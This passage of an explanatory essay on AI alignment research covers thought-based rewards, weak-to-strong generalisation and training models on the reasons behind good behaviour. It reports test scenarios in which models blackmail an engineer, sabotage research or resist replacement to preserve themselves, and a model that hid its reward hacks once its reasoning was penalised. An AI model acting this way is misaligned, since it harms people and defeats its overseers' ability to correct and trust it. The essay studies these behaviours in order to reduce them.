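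### Rewards for what an agent is thinking

In the example of the unnoticed leaks, the reward depends only on what happens in the laboratory and what people observe. Byrnes calls such rewards "behaviourist" and thinks they will eventually produce agents that scheme. He proposes studying rewards that also depend on what the agent is thinking.

*Reward Function Design*, Byrnes's introduction to the subject, explains the idea with a spider. Evolution can build a brain that reacts with alarm to the sight of a large spider, but it can't directly build one that reacts to a spider hidden behind the sofa, because the eyes can't detect it. If alarm depended on sight alone, people could feel better by closing their eyes. Byrnes suggests that the brain learns to predict its own alarm, and that this prediction can set off the alarm by itself. Believing that a spider is behind the sofa would then be unpleasant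 too.

He thinks compassion works in a similar way. A part of the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings while those people are present. When they are absent, it still reacts to thoughts about them but stops learning. So someone who harms an absent friend and gets away with it still feels bad, and doesn't gradually learn that doing so is fine.

Engineers might copy this by training a detector on the agent's internal activity. They would update the detector only when sensors had established whether there was a leak, and subtract 10 points whenever the detector indicated that the agent believed it was causing one. A leak that no sensor caught would then earn $1-10=-9$ points. The agent's estimate would move from −10 towards −9 and stay negative.

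Byrnes finds this arrangement promising because it continues some updates and stops others, but he doesn't regard it as a solution. He thinks thought-based rewards are necessary if engineers use reinforcement learning at all, but not sufficient. Curiosity, for example, is a thought-based reward that he thinks makes misalignment worse. A detector that has stopped learning can also stay wrong, like a fear of spiders that survives thousands of harmless encounters. It also has to apply the concept of a leak it learned earlier to new cases, which is again the problem of concept extrapolation.

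The detector responds to what the agent believes, so it won't help at step 340 if the agent doesn't know that the compound gives off gas. Training against the detector might also teach the agent to think about leaks in a form that the detector misses. Something like this happened in Google's small training run, where a penalty on written reasoning made the model stop mentioning its hacks.

The evidence for this idea comes from a theory about the human brain, not from an experiment with an AI system. A reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that people behave well largely because others would otherwise catch and punish them. Byrnes largely agreed, but replied that he only needs the weaker claim that some people would refuse to do serious harm even if nobody could ever find out, which means a reward system can produce such people.

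### Students that outperform their teachers

Experiments on *weak-to-strong generalisation* test whether a capable model can learn the right lesson from flawed supervision. A weak model labels some examples, a stronger model trains on those labels, and researchers compare the two models. The weak model stands in for people who supervise an AI system more capable than they are. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this set-up in 2023.

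The student can outperform the teacher because it already has knowledge that the teacher lacks. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 90% of the time if it trained on correct labels. If the student reaches 75% with the teacher's labels, it has closed half the gap. In the battery project, an agent might learn from the chemists' imperfect scores that they want materials to last, then use its better understanding of chemistry to pursue that aim.

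Later work has examined when this fails. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed a simple neural network teaching a more complex one. With plenty of data, the student corrects some of the teacher's wrong labels early in training, but further training can make the student worse. This resembles one half of Byrnes's dilemma, in which continued training fits the student to its supervisor's mistakes. In this analysis there is a good time to stop, because the student learns the true pattern first. Byrnes doubts whether that holds for values.

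*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) gives a less encouraging result about stopping training early, which Burns and colleagues had recommended. Its mathematical model assumes that the student's earlier knowledge and the teacher's labels are both biased. Suppose a material deserves a score of 9, but the student would give it 8 from earlier knowledge and the teacher labels it 6. Training briefly on the labels moves the student's score to somewhere between 6 and 8. More data of the same kind makes that score more precise but doesn't bring it to 9.

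Another approach is to use the teacher only where the student needs it. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict whether the strong model already knows the answer to a question. A version trained only on school science questions from the ARC dataset still worked to a degree on reading comprehension, common sense and mathematics. That is useful because an agent in a new situation needs to judge when to rely on its own answers. But the test questions all had known answers, and nobody could train or check such a classifier on questions without them, such as how people should feel about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

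### Teaching the reasons

Byrnes's Egyptian would be hard to test, but researchers have measured whether good behaviour carries over to situations that differ from training in more ordinary ways. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from misbehaving in invented dilemmas. In these tests, an AI agent could protect itself or its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in such ways 22% of the time.

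Nearly all the safety training for that generation of models consisted of ordinary conversations without tools. The researchers concluded that this training didn't carry over when the models acted as agents, and that the models instead fell back on what they had learned from text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good behaviour was partly tied to the Claude character.

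The researchers then trained the model further on several sets of examples:

| What the examples showed | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 22% |
| An AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI discussing its ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advising a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

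The first set of examples closely resembled the tests and always showed the right action, but it helped little. Examples that gave reasons worked much better. The advice examples resembled the tests least, because the person faced the dilemma and the AI used no tools, but they worked as well as 28 times as much text about AI agents facing temptation. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

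Training on cases too similar to a test can also hide a problem. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on invented temptations, the model almost stopped blackmailing people. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model on which Anthropic had used the broader methods.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, isolated the effect of giving reasons. They trained two copies of a small language model on different documents, then on identical examples of preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One set of documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other to a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The examples fit either value, much as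 training with the coin at the end of the level fit more than one goal, and the documents determined which value each copy learned.

The researchers used the same method against the kind of misbehaviour that Anthropic had studied. They trained models on documents about why an AI shouldn't cling to its own survival, then on short conversations. In the tests, the models had a long task as a company's email agent and a chance to avoid being replaced.

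| Model | Before | Conversations with written reasoning only | Documents, then conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents when given enough conversations that included written reasoning, so the documents may mainly reduce the number of examples needed. The study also compared ways of writing the principles. Models given only bare rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with explanations of why the rules existed.

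People could also supply new principles when a new situation arises. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to reason about whatever principles it receives, using a different random set for each training example, and tests it on principles and subjects it hasn't seen. With such a model, a chemist could write "treat any unknown sulphide as poisonous" without scoring any steps, but would still have to think of the principle in time.

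These results support Millidge's view more than the games do. Language models can extend a value well beyond the examples they learned it from, particularly when they also learn the reasons for it. But blackmail and sabotage appear throughout human writing, so the tests don't involve the kind of novelty that worries Byrnes. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited range of situations and can't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere.

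In *Broadening the training set for alignment*, Seth Herd recommends training an agent on the most important decisions before it faces them, such as whether to help a persuasive user copy the model out of its developer's control. He gives the analogy of a network trained to recognise forks with three, four and five prongs. It may not recognise a wooden fork with two, so engineers should include such cases in training and decide in advance what the answer should be.

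Herd worries most that the rest of an agent's training may contradict these lessons. If most of its rewards have taught it to seek power, a capable reasoner might conclude that a few examples describing it as a helpful assistant were wrong about its goals. Similarly, an agent that has read excellent reasons for avoiding gas leaks may still unlearn them if later training rewards it for leaks that nobody notices. Anthropic's researchers likewise don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in training that encourages it. Flawed lessons can carry over too. OpenAI found that a reward for one personality led its model to mention goblins in answers where that reward had never applied.
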